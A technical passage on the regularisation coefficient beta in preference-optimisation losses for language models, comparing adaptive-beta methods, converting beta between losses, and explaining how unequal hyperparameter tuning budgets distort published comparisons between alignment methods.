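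π_(beta/λ)(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1−λ) · π_beta(y|x)^λ.

Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model, and setting it to 1 gives the trained model. Values in between strengthen the regularisation, and values above 1 weaken it. In the example with two responses and a divided panel, the model trained at beta 1 gives A odds of 3 to 1. With λ = 2 the odds become 9 to 1, which is the optimum for beta 0.5.

Normalising this formula would require a sum over all possible responses, so in practice one mixes the models token by token. If f_beta and f_ref are the two models' logits, the raw scores that a softmax turns into probabilities, the next token comes from

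softmax( λ·f_beta + (1−λ)·f_ref ).

This approximation does not account for what can follow each token. Suppose both models choose the first token, a or b, with equal probability, and agree on everything after a. After b, the reference model continues with c or d equally often, while the trained model picks c 90% of the time. With λ = 2, the exact formula raises the probability of b to 62%, because b can lead to c, which the trained model favours more than the reference model does. Token mixing raises the probability of c after b to almost 99%, but leaves b at 50% because it calculates the first token's probabilities without using those of later tokens.

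The derivation also assumes that the trained model is the optimum for its beta, which real runs seldom reach. Mixing therefore shows how weaker or stronger regularisation would change this model, but a new run at beta/λ could produce a different one. Values of λ well above 1 are the riskiest, since they multiply the faults training introduced as well as the improvements. If training lowered the logit of the end-of-sequence token by 2 relative to the others, λ = 5 lowers it by 10.

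Developers still need to tune the regularisation strength, but this takes much less compute because trying another λ requires only new responses. They can score several values on validation prompts, then either retrain at the chosen beta or keep mixing, which requires running both models for every token. *DeRaDiff* (2026) adapts the idea to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps, and describes the language-model version as having both empirical and theoretical support.

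### Adjusting beta for each batch

Realignment applies one strength to the whole model, but Wu and colleagues argue that the best beta varies within a dataset. They compared two sets of preference pairs based on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. They called the original pairs "low gap" because both responses came from similar models. For the "high gap" set, they kept the preferred responses and replaced the rejected ones with the output of a weaker model, a fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B. Raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia from 42% to 33% on the low-gap pairs, but a larger beta helped on the high-gap pairs.

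This result fits the theory of unanimous labels, in which only a large beta or early stopping limits the margin. If it also held for larger models, training on the preference pairs behind Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 would need a larger beta too, because those pairs also match a strong model's response with a weak model's.

β-DPO measures the gap with the model's own implicit rewards. For pair i, M_i is beta₀·Δ, where beta₀ is a starting value, usually 0.1. Each batch then gets

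beta_batch = beta₀ · [1 + α·(average M_i in the batch − M₀)].

The new setting α controls how much beta changes with the gap. M₀ is a running average of the gap, updated after each batch as 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the batch average. With α at 0.6 and M₀ at 1, a batch with an average gap of 1.5 gets a beta of 0.13, and one with an average gap of 0.5 gets 0.07.

β-DPO also filters outliers. A very large gap suggests a pair with little left to teach, and a very negative one suggests a wrong label. Each pair receives a weight of exp(−(M_i − M₀)²/(2s²)), where s is a running estimate of the standard deviation of the gaps. The algorithm then draws 80% of the batch without replacement in proportion to these weights. A pair three standard deviations from the average has about a hundredth of the weight of a typical pair, so it rarely survives.

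| Win rate on Helpful and Harmless data | Pythia 410M | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.2% | 51.5% |
| With changing beta only | 27.2% | 55.2% |
| With filtering only | 29.0% | 53.4% |
| β-DPO (both) | 30.2% | 57.1% |

Filtering accounts for most of the gain in the small model, and the changing beta accounts for most of it in the larger one. Wu and colleagues also tried giving each pair its own beta. When 40% of the pairs were high gap, DPO won 29.2% of comparisons, the per-batch version 34.9% and the per-pair version 16.8%. They attribute the poor per-pair result to outliers, which push individual betas to extremes. With α at 0.6, the formula gives a negative beta to any pair whose gap is more than 1.7 below M₀, which trains the model towards the rejected response unless the code sets a floor. Averaging over a batch makes this much less likely.

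On AlpacaEval 2, β-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 40.4% to 43.4%, and that of Mistral 7B Instruct from 21.0% to 23.6%. The Mistral gain depends on the baseline, because Meng and colleagues had reported 26.8% for ordinary DPO, higher than β-DPO's score, in the set-up that Wu and colleagues say they followed.

β-DPO mostly moves the tuning elsewhere. It still needs beta₀, and it adds α, the share of pairs to filter and the speed of the running averages. Wu and colleagues recommend filtering 20% by default, but in their own sweep the best share was 30% for the 2.8-billion-parameter model and 50% for the smallest one. The best α usually lay between 0.6 and 1. Lee and colleagues add that the result depends on the micro-batch size, the number of pairs processed together on the hardware, because the method averages over those pairs.

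### Adjusting beta for each pair

Lee and colleagues propose ε-DPO, which uses token mixing during training to test whether a slightly different beta would suit a pair better. For a small number ε, it considers a lower and a higher value:

beta⁻ = beta/(1+ε), beta⁺ = beta/(1−ε).

Mixing with λ = 1+ε estimates the model for beta⁻, and λ = 1−ε the one for beta⁺. DPO computes both models' logits anyway, so this takes no additional passes through the network. At each training step, the algorithm

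1. computes log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) for each pair under the current model and both estimates;
2. uses beta⁻ for the pair if this gap shrinks steadily as beta rises, beta⁺ if it grows steadily, and the current beta otherwise;
3. updates the model with the DPO loss, then sets beta to the average of the values used in the batch.

With the exact formula for whole responses, the test would be trivial. The log-probability gap would be the reference model's gap plus λ·Δ, so the algorithm would lower beta for every pair with a positive margin and raise it for every pair with a negative one. Token mixing changes the result because it normalises at every token. Near λ = 1, the gap changes with λ at the rate

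Δ − (D_w − D_l),

where D_w is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, added up over the positions of the preferred response, and D_l is the same sum for the rejected one. A long response accumulates more divergence, so the test tends to raise beta when the preferred response is the longer one. One published example shows a preferred response about three times as long as the rejected one. The test favoured a higher beta for it despite a clearly positive margin of 30.4.

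On average, ε-DPO raises beta for pairs with small margins, while β-DPO lowers it. Lee and colleagues think these pairs are confusing examples that should get a stronger gradient. Wu and colleagues found that dropping the 20% of pairs with the largest gradients improved results, and they suspect that many of those pairs are mislabelled. The two methods thus rest on opposite guesses about the same pairs, and which is right probably depends on how noisy the labels are.

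The disagreement matters less than it seems because ε is small. Lee and colleagues set it to 0.01, so the betas within a batch differ by at most 2%. Only the shared beta accumulates changes from step to step. If three quarters of the pairs in every batch lowered it and one quarter raised it, 500 steps would take it from 0.01 to below 0.001. ε-DPO may therefore work mainly as an automatic schedule for a single beta. One could test this by recording the shared beta over a run, then training again on the same schedule with one beta for every pair in a batch.

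In the UltraFeedback experiments with Llama 3 8B Instruct, ε-DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.3% for DPO. With Mistral 7B Instruct, the rates were 35.6% and 26.8%. Lee and colleagues took the DPO figures from Meng and colleagues, while for their own method they searched four learning rates and three values of ε. In another experiment, they trained Gemma 2 2B on the Helpful and Harmless data at betas of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, keeping the other settings fixed and using one learning rate for all methods. A small reward model, PairRM, was the judge. ε-DPO's best win rate was again higher than DPO's. It also reached a better quality–KL frontier than TR-DPO, which keeps beta constant but updates the reference model during training.

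ε-DPO replaces a search over beta with a starting beta and a search over ε. Larger values of ε made the KL divergence and the win rate rise faster, but gave worse results early in training, so ε acts partly as a speed setting.

### Removing beta

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, drop both beta and the reference model. Let a_w and a_l be the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and rejected responses. The loss is

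loss = −exp(a_w) + exp(a_l).

Each exponential is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, or the inverse of the response's perplexity. An average log-probability of −0.5 gives 0.61, and an average of −3 gives 0.05. These values are also the size of the gradient with respect to each average, so the gradient for a rejected response shrinks as the response becomes less probable. In DPO, the gradients with respect to the two responses' log-probabilities are equal in size. Xiao and colleagues argue that their loss is more balanced and keeps training from lowering the probability of the preferred response along with that of the rejected one. In their comparison on Mistral 7B, the preferred responses lost less probability with their loss than with SimPO at every SimPO setting shown.

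SimPER's formula still involves a choice, because each average could be multiplied by a constant k before taking the exponential. This constant, which SimPER fixes at 1, would control how soon the push fades, much as beta does in DPO. The loss also lacks the restraint that mixed labels provide in DPO. In the two-response example, if A and B are one token each and 75% of the annotators prefer A, the average loss is −0.5 times the probability of A minus that of B. This loss is lowest when all the probability is on A, which is also DPO's result in the limit as beta approaches zero. Only the learning rate, the number of steps and the limits of the network then keep the model near its starting point.

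Using five base models, Xiao and colleagues still report gains of up to 5.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 over the best earlier methods, and the best average rank on ten benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Liao and colleagues, who propose a competing method, confirm the strong scores but say they found training less stable. They give no measurements of this instability.

Their own method, RMiPO, keeps beta and adapts another setting. SimPO's loss includes a target margin γ, the amount by which the preferred response's score should exceed the rejected one's. RMiPO computes γ for each pair from pointwise mutual information, PMI = log π(y|x) − log π(y), which measures how much the prompt raises the probability of a response. This removes the head start that stock phrases have. With D as the preferred response's PMI minus the rejected one's,

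γ = 0.3 + 1.3 · exp(−max(0, D)).

γ is 1.6 when the prompt favours the rejected response, and it falls towards 0.3 as D grows. At D = 5, it is within 0.01 of the minimum. The PMI values of whole responses can easily differ by more than 5, so γ may mostly be close to either 1.6 or 0.3, with few values in between.

Liao and colleagues leave beta fixed at 2, arguing that it scales the gradient without moving the optimum. That is incorrect because beta also appears inside the sigmoid, and in the two-response example the optimal margin is ln 3 divided by beta. They concede in their limitations that RMiPO works only if beta lies in a reasonable range. The end points of 0.3 and 1.6 are also the lowest and highest γ values they list for SimPO, so the fixed constants draw on earlier tuning.

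With Llama 3 8B Instruct, RMiPO scored 49.1% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, SimPER 48.5%, ε-DPO 46.4% and β-DPO 43.4%. The lead over SimPER is well within the noise for 805 prompts. The figures for DPO, β-DPO and ε-DPO match earlier publications to the decimal, although the paper describes extensive tuning of every baseline, so they may not come from new runs. The search ranges that it lists show how much tuning each loss requires:

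| Method | Fixed in advance | Searched | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | nothing | 3 values of beta | 3 |
| β-DPO | starting beta of 0.1 | 4 values of α, 6 filtering shares | 24 |
| ε-DPO | starting beta of 0.01 | 3 values of ε | 3 |
| SimPER | nothing | nothing | 1 |
| RMiPO | beta of 2, γ from 0.3 to 1.6 | nothing | 1 |

By this count, β-DPO needs eight times as many runs as DPO, which it is meant to make less sensitive to beta, and only SimPER and RMiPO avoid a search. But the table covers only settings in the loss, and every method also has a learning rate. In the search by Lee and colleagues, the best learning rate for ε-DPO was 0.0000003 on Mistral and 0.0000007 on Llama 3, with the same starting beta and the same ε. SimPER has no reference model to limit how far the trained model moves from its starting point, so the learning rate largely determines that distance.

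## Does the same beta mean the same thing in other methods?

A beta of 2 is ordinary for SimPO but twenty times the usual default for DPO. The two losses multiply different quantities by beta, so comparing the values doesn't show which loss restrains the model more. In other losses the coefficient is a target or a weight. ORPO, a popular method, had no beta until other researchers added one.

The table gives seven losses for a single preference pair. Here ρ is the log of the ratio between the trained and reference models' probabilities of a response, so the margin Δ is ρ_w − ρ_l. The symbol n is the number of tokens in the response, a is their average log-probability, and o is the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), of the average token probability p = e^a. The last column shows the values that Meng and colleagues tried for chat models, except in the row for length-normalised DPO (LN-DPO), which *A Practical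 Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposed and tested.

| Method | Loss | What the coefficient does | Unit | Values searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(beta·Δ) | beta scales the margin | per nat | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| LN-DPO | −log σ(beta·(ρ_w/n_w − ρ_l/n_l)) | beta scales the margin per token | tokens per nat | 1.0 to 3.5 |
| IPO | (Δ − 1/(2·beta))² | beta sets a target margin | per nat | 0.01 to 1.0 |
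| SimPO | −log σ(beta·(a_w − a_l) − γ) | beta scales the gap per token; γ/beta is the gap required | beta: tokens per nat; γ: none | beta 2.0 to 2.5; γ 0.3 to 1.6 |
| KTO | −σ(beta·ρ_w − z) − σ(z − beta·ρ_l) | beta scales each response's log-ratio | per nat | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SLiC | max(0, δ − log π_θ(y_w) + log π_θ(y_l)) − λ·log π_θ(y_w) | δ sets a target gap; λ weights the supervised term | δ: nats; λ: none | δ 0.1 to 2.0; λ 0.1 to 10 |
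| ORPO | −a_w − λ·log σ(o_w − o_l) | λ weights the preference term | none | 0.1 to 2.0 |

The sigmoid takes a number without units, so beta's units must cancel the margin's. DPO's margin is in nats, so its beta is per nat. LN-DPO's margin is in nats per token and is far smaller for the same pair of models, so its beta has to be larger to compensate.

### Losses on whole responses

IPO was designed to keep the optimal margin finite, and it uses beta to set that margin, which is 5 nats at a beta of 0.1 and 50 nats at 0.01. In Kruzhilov's list of losses, IPO's gradient with respect to the margin is 2·(Δ − 1/(2·beta)), so its size at the start of training is 1/beta. In DPO, beta multiplies the gradient, so lowering beta tenfold makes DPO's initial gradient ten times smaller and IPO's ten times larger. At a beta of 0.01, the initial gradient is 0.005 in size for DPO and 100 for IPO. AdamW removes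 most of the effect of this difference, but with plain SGD a learning rate that suited one loss would be useless for the other. The version of IPO in Rafailov and colleagues' over-optimisation study uses a target margin of 1/beta instead of 1/(2·beta).

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) does not need pairs, because it learns from single responses marked as good or bad. Its beta is per nat, as in DPO, but it multiplies the log-ratio of one response, which the loss compares with a baseline z (beta times an estimate of the KL divergence). Suppose a margin of 20 nats comes half from each response and z is close to zero. At a beta of 0.1, the sigmoid then receives 2 in DPO and only 1 in KTO, so KTO would need a beta of 0.2 to saturate at the same margin. (Meng and colleagues print KTO's second term with a plus sign. That would reward the model for making rejected responses more probable, so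 it is presumably a slip.)

SLiC uses a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the preferred response is δ nats more probable than the rejected one. The form in the table has neither a reference model nor a beta, although Meng and colleagues list a range for "beta" that presumably refers to δ. Rafailov and colleagues' version, max(0, 1 − beta·Δ), has both and falls to zero at a margin of 1/beta. A larger δ therefore corresponds to a smaller beta. A δ of 2 nats corresponds to a beta of 0.5, and a δ of 0.1 to a beta of 10.

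When beta is 0.1 in all three losses, IPO reduces the margin if it exceeds 5 nats, this hinge loss stops increasing it at 10 nats, and DPO keeps increasing it.

### Losses on the average token

SimPO compares the two responses' average log-probabilities and requires the preferred one to be ahead by γ/beta nats per token. At exactly that gap the loss is ln 2, the same as DPO's at a margin of zero. *AlphaPO* (Gupta, Tang and colleagues, 2025) explains that γ influences the size of the margin and beta determines how closely the loss resembles a hinge. For example, when the gap exceeds the requirement by 0.2 nats per token, the push to widen it is still 80% of its value at the required gap if beta is 2, but only 24% if beta is 10.

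So readers can infer little about a SimPO run's training objective from beta alone. Meng and colleagues report a beta of 2.0 or 2.5 in all four of their main set-ups.

| Model | Beta | γ | Required gap, γ/beta (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 |
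| Llama 3 8B Instruct, relabelled data | 10 | 3.0 | 0.30 |

A gap of 0.80 means that the preferred response's typical token must be 2.2 times as probable as the rejected one's, while a gap of 0.12 means 1.13 times. The last row comes from a later experiment in which a stronger reward model chose the preference pairs. Its beta is four times that of the row above, yet its required gap is about half as large. That beta is probably the large value recommended for Llama 3 8B Instruct in the SimPO paper's footnote.

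A large beta also has a different limit without a reference model. If the reference model in the two-response example favours B by 9 to 1 and 75% of the panel prefer A, the odds under DPO approach 9 to 1 for B as beta grows. SimPO with γ at zero and one token per response has its optimum where beta·(a_A − a_B) = ln 3, so its odds approach 1 to 1 as beta grows, wherever the model started. In real runs a larger SimPO beta lowered the KL divergence, but it can only have done this by making the push fade sooner, since the loss has no term for the starting point.

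LN-DPO keeps the reference model. Ahrabian and colleagues point out that it amounts to SimPO with a different required gap for each pair, equal to the reference model's own gap in average log-probability. They added length normalisation because the log-ratio varies more for longer responses, so long responses can dominate the loss in plain DPO.

### Converting a grid from one scale to the other

If both responses in a pair have n tokens, LN-DPO's margin is Δ/n, so an LN-DPO beta of b gives exactly the same loss as a DPO beta of b/n. For 120-token responses, the LN-DPO betas of 1.0 to 3.5 that Ahrabian and colleagues tried are equivalent to DPO betas of 0.008 to 0.029.

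They tried DPO itself at five values.

| DPO beta | Equivalent LN-DPO beta at 120 tokens | Within the LN-DPO range (1.0 to 3.5)? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.2 | yes |
| 0.05 | 6 | no |
| 0.1 | 12 | no |
| 0.3 | 36 | no |
| 0.5 | 60 | no |

Four of the five DPO values regularised more strongly than any value tried for LN-DPO, and the highest was 17 times as strong as LN-DPO's highest. Both grids look reasonable for their methods, but the DPO grid covers a factor of 50 in strength, mostly at the strong end, while the LN-DPO grid covers a factor of 3.5 near the weak end.

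Ahrabian and colleagues concluded that DPO is the more fragile method. Averaged over their grids, LN-DPO and SimPO scored higher than DPO, and many DPO runs never improved on the supervised fine-tuned model. The mismatch in strength may explain part of that result. This is an inference from the arithmetic, which the paper does not test. A beta of 0.3 or 0.5 would be expected to keep runs close to the fine-tuned model they start from, especially at the lower learning rates in the search.

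The mismatch probably doesn't explain all of the difference in variability. DPO's scores varied more as beta fell, and its lowest beta, 0.01, is within the range tested for LN-DPO, whose scores were comparatively steady there. Ahrabian and colleagues also say they widened their ranges until the results levelled off or became extremely variable, so they did not pick the DPO values carelessly. A cleaner test would be to run DPO at betas from 0.008 to 0.029 and compare the spread of its scores with LN-DPO's.

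One assumption behind the conversion is a length of 120 tokens, the average for responses written by the best DPO model. The training responses may have been longer or shorter, but the conclusion does not depend much on length. Four of the five DPO values exceed the LN-DPO range at any length above 70 tokens, and all five do above 350 tokens.

The assumption that both responses in a pair have the same length is more serious. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of a 200-token preferred response by 10 nats and that of a 50-token rejected response by 5 nats. DPO's margin is +5 nats, so the pair counts as correctly ordered. LN-DPO's margin is 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05 nats per token, so the same pair counts as wrongly ordered. No choice of beta can make the two methods agree on this pair, and in a dataset where preferred responses are systematically longer, the conversion is only a guide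 to the order of magnitude.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned DPO and SimPO separately on the same data, which allows a rough check. If length were the only difference, the best SimPO beta would equal the best DPO beta multiplied by the number of tokens in a typical response.

| Task and model | Best DPO beta | Best SimPO beta | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 |
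| Chat, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.01 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Chat, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.003 | 1.0 | 333 |
| Chat, Mistral 7B | 0.005 | 2.0 | 400 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1 | 20 | 200 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.05 | 20 | 400 |

The ratio is smallest for summaries, which are short, and one or two orders of magnitude larger for chat answers and worked solutions, as expected if it grows with length. However, the three chat models were trained on the same preference pairs and their ratios still differ by a factor of four, so length does not fully explain the differences. The grids were coarse, the best learning rates differed, and 20 was the highest SimPO beta tried on mathematics, so the best value there may be higher.

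### Adding a beta to ORPO and ASFT

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one loss. Gupta and colleagues credit it with the idea of using the average log-probability instead of the sum, which SimPO later adopted. Its coefficient λ only sets the weight of the preference term relative to the supervised term. Like any fixed weight, it doesn't change the gap at which the gradient fades. Gorbatovski and colleagues warn that some codebases call this weight "beta". In such code, a beta of 0.1 multiplies the preference term by 0.1 and is unrelated to a DPO beta of 0.1.

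They wanted to compare ORPO and a similar method, aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), with the DPO family. To do so they moved the supervised term into a separate earlier stage and put a true beta inside the preference terms:

ORPO: loss = −log σ( beta·o_w − beta·o_l )

ASFT: loss = −log σ( beta·o_w ) − log σ( −beta·o_l )

At beta = 1 these are the original preference terms. The ASFT loss then simplifies to −log p_w − log(1 − p_l), because the sigmoid of a log-odds is the probability. Minimising it raises the average token probability of the preferred response and independently lowers that of the rejected one.

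Beta changes how long the loss keeps pushing on a response whose probability has already moved in the right direction. If a rejected response's average token probability has fallen to 0.1, its log-odds o_l is −2.2. Apart from an overall factor of beta, ASFT pushes o_l down with a strength of σ(beta·o_l), which is 0.10 at beta 1, 0.45 at beta 0.1 and almost 0.50 at beta 0.001. The overall factor mostly cancels under Adam, the optimiser used in these experiments. The original methods had therefore been running with a beta of 1 that nobody had chosen.

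Gorbatovski and colleagues measured how much fixing beta at 1 had hurt performance. They took the best learning rate for each method at that beta as the baseline, then tuned beta.

| | ORPO: best beta | ORPO: gain | ASFT: best beta | ASFT: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Llama 3.2 3B (win rate) | 0.5 | 7.0 points | 0.001 | 43.4 points |
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3.1 8B (length-controlled) | 0.5 | 3.46 points | 0.1 | 8.27 points |

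ASFT won 87.2% of the summary comparisons with its best beta. The gain from tuning beta implies that it won about 44% at beta 1, not far above the model's 35.6% before preference training. Anyone who tested only the original loss would have concluded that ASFT was a poor method for summarisation.

The smaller gains are less certain. The tuned version had several times as many configurations to choose from, and the best one was chosen on the same benchmark used to report the score, which inflates the result of whichever method gets the longer search. AlpacaEval 2 scores in this set-up also had a standard error of about 0.8 points, so some of ORPO's 3.46-point gain may be luck. Selection and noise can't explain a gain of 43 points, but that gain came from a beta of 0.001, far outside the main ASFT grid of 0.05 to 2.0, which was among extra values tried for the summarisation task.

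The new beta does not keep the model close to a reference model either. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that ORPO and ASFT do not start from a KL divergence near zero at high beta.

### One grid for every loss

On the chat data, the best betas for Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.0003 to 1.0 across eight losses. NCA and Cal-DPO, which score each response separately, had the lowest, and SimPO had the highest. The DPO grid, from 0.001 to 0.1, would have missed the best value for four of the eight losses. Gorbatovski and colleagues avoided this by giving most losses their own range.

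Each loss needs its own search range, and that range must include the values that work best. Meng and colleagues searched IPO's beta from 0.01 to 1.0, which by the printed formula sets target margins from 50 nats down to 0.5. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that 0.001, a target of 500 nats, worked best on all three of their chat models. One of these was Mistral 7B, trained with much the same data and range of learning rates as Meng and colleagues used.

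A model may never reach a margin of 500 nats, and the target then mainly keeps the push from fading. At a margin of 50 nats, IPO at its best beta for Llama 3.1 8B (0.001) has lost 10% of its initial push, and DPO at its own best beta (0.003) has lost 7.5%. If both had used 0.01, IPO would have lost all of its push at that margin and DPO 24%.

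## How does unequal tuning distort a comparison between methods?

Suppose two alignment methods are equally good. A researcher tries each with randomly chosen configurations, and both methods' scores on a benchmark average 20 with a standard deviation of 3. If she reports only the best score for each method, the result depends on how many configurations she tried.

| Configurations tried | Expected best score |
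|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 23.5 |
| 12 | 24.9 |
| 24 | 25.8 |
| 48 | 26.7 |

If two methods are equally good but one is tested with 5 configurations and the other with 24, the one with 24 appears more than two points better. It also wins 83% of the time, because each of the 29 configurations is equally likely to score best and 24 of them belong to it. Even a better method can lose this way. If the method with 5 configurations averaged 22, its expected best score would be 25.5, still below the other method's 25.8.

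The table assumes that scores are independent and normally distributed, which is only roughly true of real searches. Neighbouring values on a grid give similar scores, so trying 24 configurations on a fine grid helps less than 24 independent tries would. Extra tries add little when most settings score close to a ceiling and a few fail badly, but more than the table shows when only a few settings work well. The 83% figure assumes independence but not a normal distribution.

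### Luck in the winning score

Configurations' scores differ partly because of real differences in quality and partly because of luck in the random seed and the test prompts. Suppose luck alone has a standard deviation of 1.5. (For a score near 20% on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, the limited number of prompts contributes about 1.4.) Luck then accounts for a quarter of the variance and, on average, a quarter of the winner's lead over the mean.

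If the researcher picks each method's best configuration on the test set and trains it only once, the reported score includes luck from the seed and the prompts. Retraining with new seeds and testing on new prompts would lower the expected score from 25.8 to 24.4 for the method with 24 configurations, and from 23.5 to 22.6 for the method with five. The gap would shrink from about 2.4 points to 1.8. The remaining 1.8 points come from the better settings that the longer search found, so they don't show that the method is better.

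Experiments confirm that the winning configuration in a search tends to have been lucky. *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (2018) reports that the best result in random searches of 100 trials usually came from a lucky seed, so the experimenters retrained the winning configuration seven times and reported the mean. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017), the winners' validation scores were about one standard deviation better than the average of their reruns. Fixing the seed removed little of this variation, because the hardware added numbers in a different order each time, which changed the rounding errors.

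### Quality as a function of the tuning budget

A best score says little unless one knows how long the search was. Card, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting expected validation performance, the score one can expect from the best of n random configurations, for every n up to the number actually trained. For each observed score v, let F(v) be the share of runs that scored v or less, and G(v) the share that scored less than v. Then

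expected best of n = sum over observed scores v of v · [F(v)^n − G(v)^n].

F(v)^n is the chance that n randomly drawn runs all score v or less. Subtracting G(v)^n, the chance that they all score below v, leaves the chance that the best of them scores exactly v. The calculation uses runs that the search has already produced, so it needs no further training.

In a hypothetical example, three runs of a stable method score 20, 21 and 22, and three runs of a sensitive method score 10, 20 and 26.

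| Budget n | Steady, by the formula | Touchy, by the formula | Steady, corrected | Touchy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0 | 18.7 | 21.0 | 18.7 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 22.2 | 21.7 | 24.0 |
| 3 | 21.7 | 23.9 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

The two curves cross, so the steady method is the better choice for someone who can do only one run, and the sensitive method is better for anyone who can do two or more.

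The corrected columns use the method from *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020). The original formula can draw the same run more than once, so its "best of three" may be a single run counted three times. Tang and colleagues prove that this makes the estimate too low on average, and instead average the best result over sets of n different runs. The correction is larger for the more sensitive method because its results vary more between runs.

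This bias can reverse a ranking. In simulations based on real document-classification results, Tang and colleagues compared an LSTM, a recurrent network that was hard to tune, with a simpler network. The LSTM was truly better at budgets of 20 to 25 configurations, but the original formula, applied to 25 runs, ranked it lower on average. They also found that the usual bootstrap confidence intervals for such curves are too narrow. With 50 runs and a budget of 20, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

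Such curves also cross in real experiments. Card and colleagues trained logistic regression and a convolutional network to classify the sentiment of sentences, using 50 random configurations of each. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of fewer than 10 configurations, and the network was better for larger ones. The best logistic regression run reached 39.8% accuracy, and the best network run reached 40.5%. The comparison also depends on whether the budget is measured in runs or in computing time. One run took 1.6 seconds for logistic regression on an ordinary processor and 39 seconds for the network on a graphics card, so ten runs of the network took about as long as 250 of logistic regression.

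A comparison with unequal tuning budgets can still be informative if the method with the smaller budget wins, because, as Card and colleagues point out, tuning that method further cannot overturn the result. If the method with the larger budget wins, either the method or the budget may be responsible. Melis and colleagues consider it nearly unavoidable that developers tune a new model more extensively while building it, so papers that introduce a method usually face this ambiguity.

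### How this happens in alignment research

The simplest distortion comes from comparing a tuned method with a baseline left at its default setting. In the sweep by Liu and colleagues, Mistral 7B scored 14.0% on AlpacaEval 2 at DPO's default beta of 0.1 and 16.3% at 0.01. A new method that scored 15% would beat DPO at the default beta but lose to it at 0.01.

Copying settings from another dataset can hurt a model's score much more. Melis and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower for models that predict text better, on a set of Wikipedia articles. A small LSTM had a perplexity of 83.2 with settings tuned on a different dataset, and 69.1 with settings tuned on the articles. Copying settings between methods is also risky. Meng and colleagues noticed that the best learning rate differs between preference losses and greatly affects the scores, so using one rate for all of them favours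 the losses it suits.

Sweeping beta at a fixed learning rate can also favour the new method. If that learning rate came from the new method's own search, DPO is trained at a rate chosen for the other method.

A grid search can also cover too narrow a range. The best DPO beta that Meng and colleagues found, 0.01, was the lowest they tried. A lower value might have done better, as 0.005 later did for Gorbatovski and colleagues on Mistral 7B. But SimPO might also have improved with a wider search, because in three of the four main set-ups the chosen learning rate or γ (SimPO's target margin) was the highest or lowest value tried.

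Methods with more hyperparameters tend to get more tuning runs. Meng and colleagues searched two values of β, six of γ and four learning rates for SimPO, compared with three values of β and four learning rates for DPO. If they tried every combination, they ran 48 configurations of SimPO and 12 of DPO. SimPO would then have the best run 80% of the time even if the two methods were equally good, assuming independent scores.

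The extra tries do not necessarily explain SimPO's lead. On the Mistral 7B base model, SimPO scored 21.5% and DPO 15.1%. Under the assumptions of the first table, moving from 12 to 48 configurations raises the expected best score by 0.6 standard deviations, so explaining the 6.4-point gap this way would require a standard deviation of more than 10 points between configurations. In Liu and colleagues' sweep on a similar model, scores ranged only from 12.4% to 16.3%, although that sweep did not vary the learning rate. Poor placement of the DPO grid is a more serious concern here than its number of points.

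Finally, an error in a baseline's code can lower its score at every setting, and a longer search won't reveal it. Even correct code can differ from the original method. Meng and colleagues note that they trained KTO with Adam, whereas its developers had used RMSProp. Some codebases also call ORPO's weight "beta", so someone could easily give it a value meant for DPO.

### What recent papers searched

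Meng and colleagues write that earlier research may have underestimated the importance of tuning, "potentially leading to suboptimal baseline results", and say that they tuned all methods thoroughly. After preliminary experiments with three batch sizes and up to three epochs, they used a batch size of 128 and one epoch for every method. For one model, they chose the sampling temperature using DPO and applied it to all the other methods, which if anything favours DPO.

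Their DPO scores have since become a standard baseline. The table compares SimPO's hyperparameter search with those of three methods from 2025 and 2026.

| Method | Search for the new method | Search for DPO |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO (Meng and colleagues) | 2 betas, 6 values of γ, 4 learning rates | 3 betas, 4 learning rates |
| ε-DPO (Lee and colleagues) | 3 values of ε, 4 learning rates | No new search; scores from Meng and colleagues |
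| RMiPO (Liao and colleagues) | No search over settings in the loss | 3 betas listed; scores identical to earlier published ones |
| Normalised DPO loss (Kruzhilov) | Settings converted from the standard loss | The same settings and number of seeds |

ε-DPO and its DPO baseline were tuned over the same number of configurations, up to 12 each. But Lee and colleagues knew the score they had to beat while developing their method, and nobody was still working to improve DPO's score. The same applies to RMiPO if its baseline scores were copied. One DPO search from 2024, whose best beta was at the edge of the grid, would then support the claims of at least three papers.

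Kruzhilov's comparison is the most even and also the one that found no significant difference. That fits the idea that equal treatment shrinks gains, but it is weak evidence because Kruzhilov expected the two losses to be equivalent.

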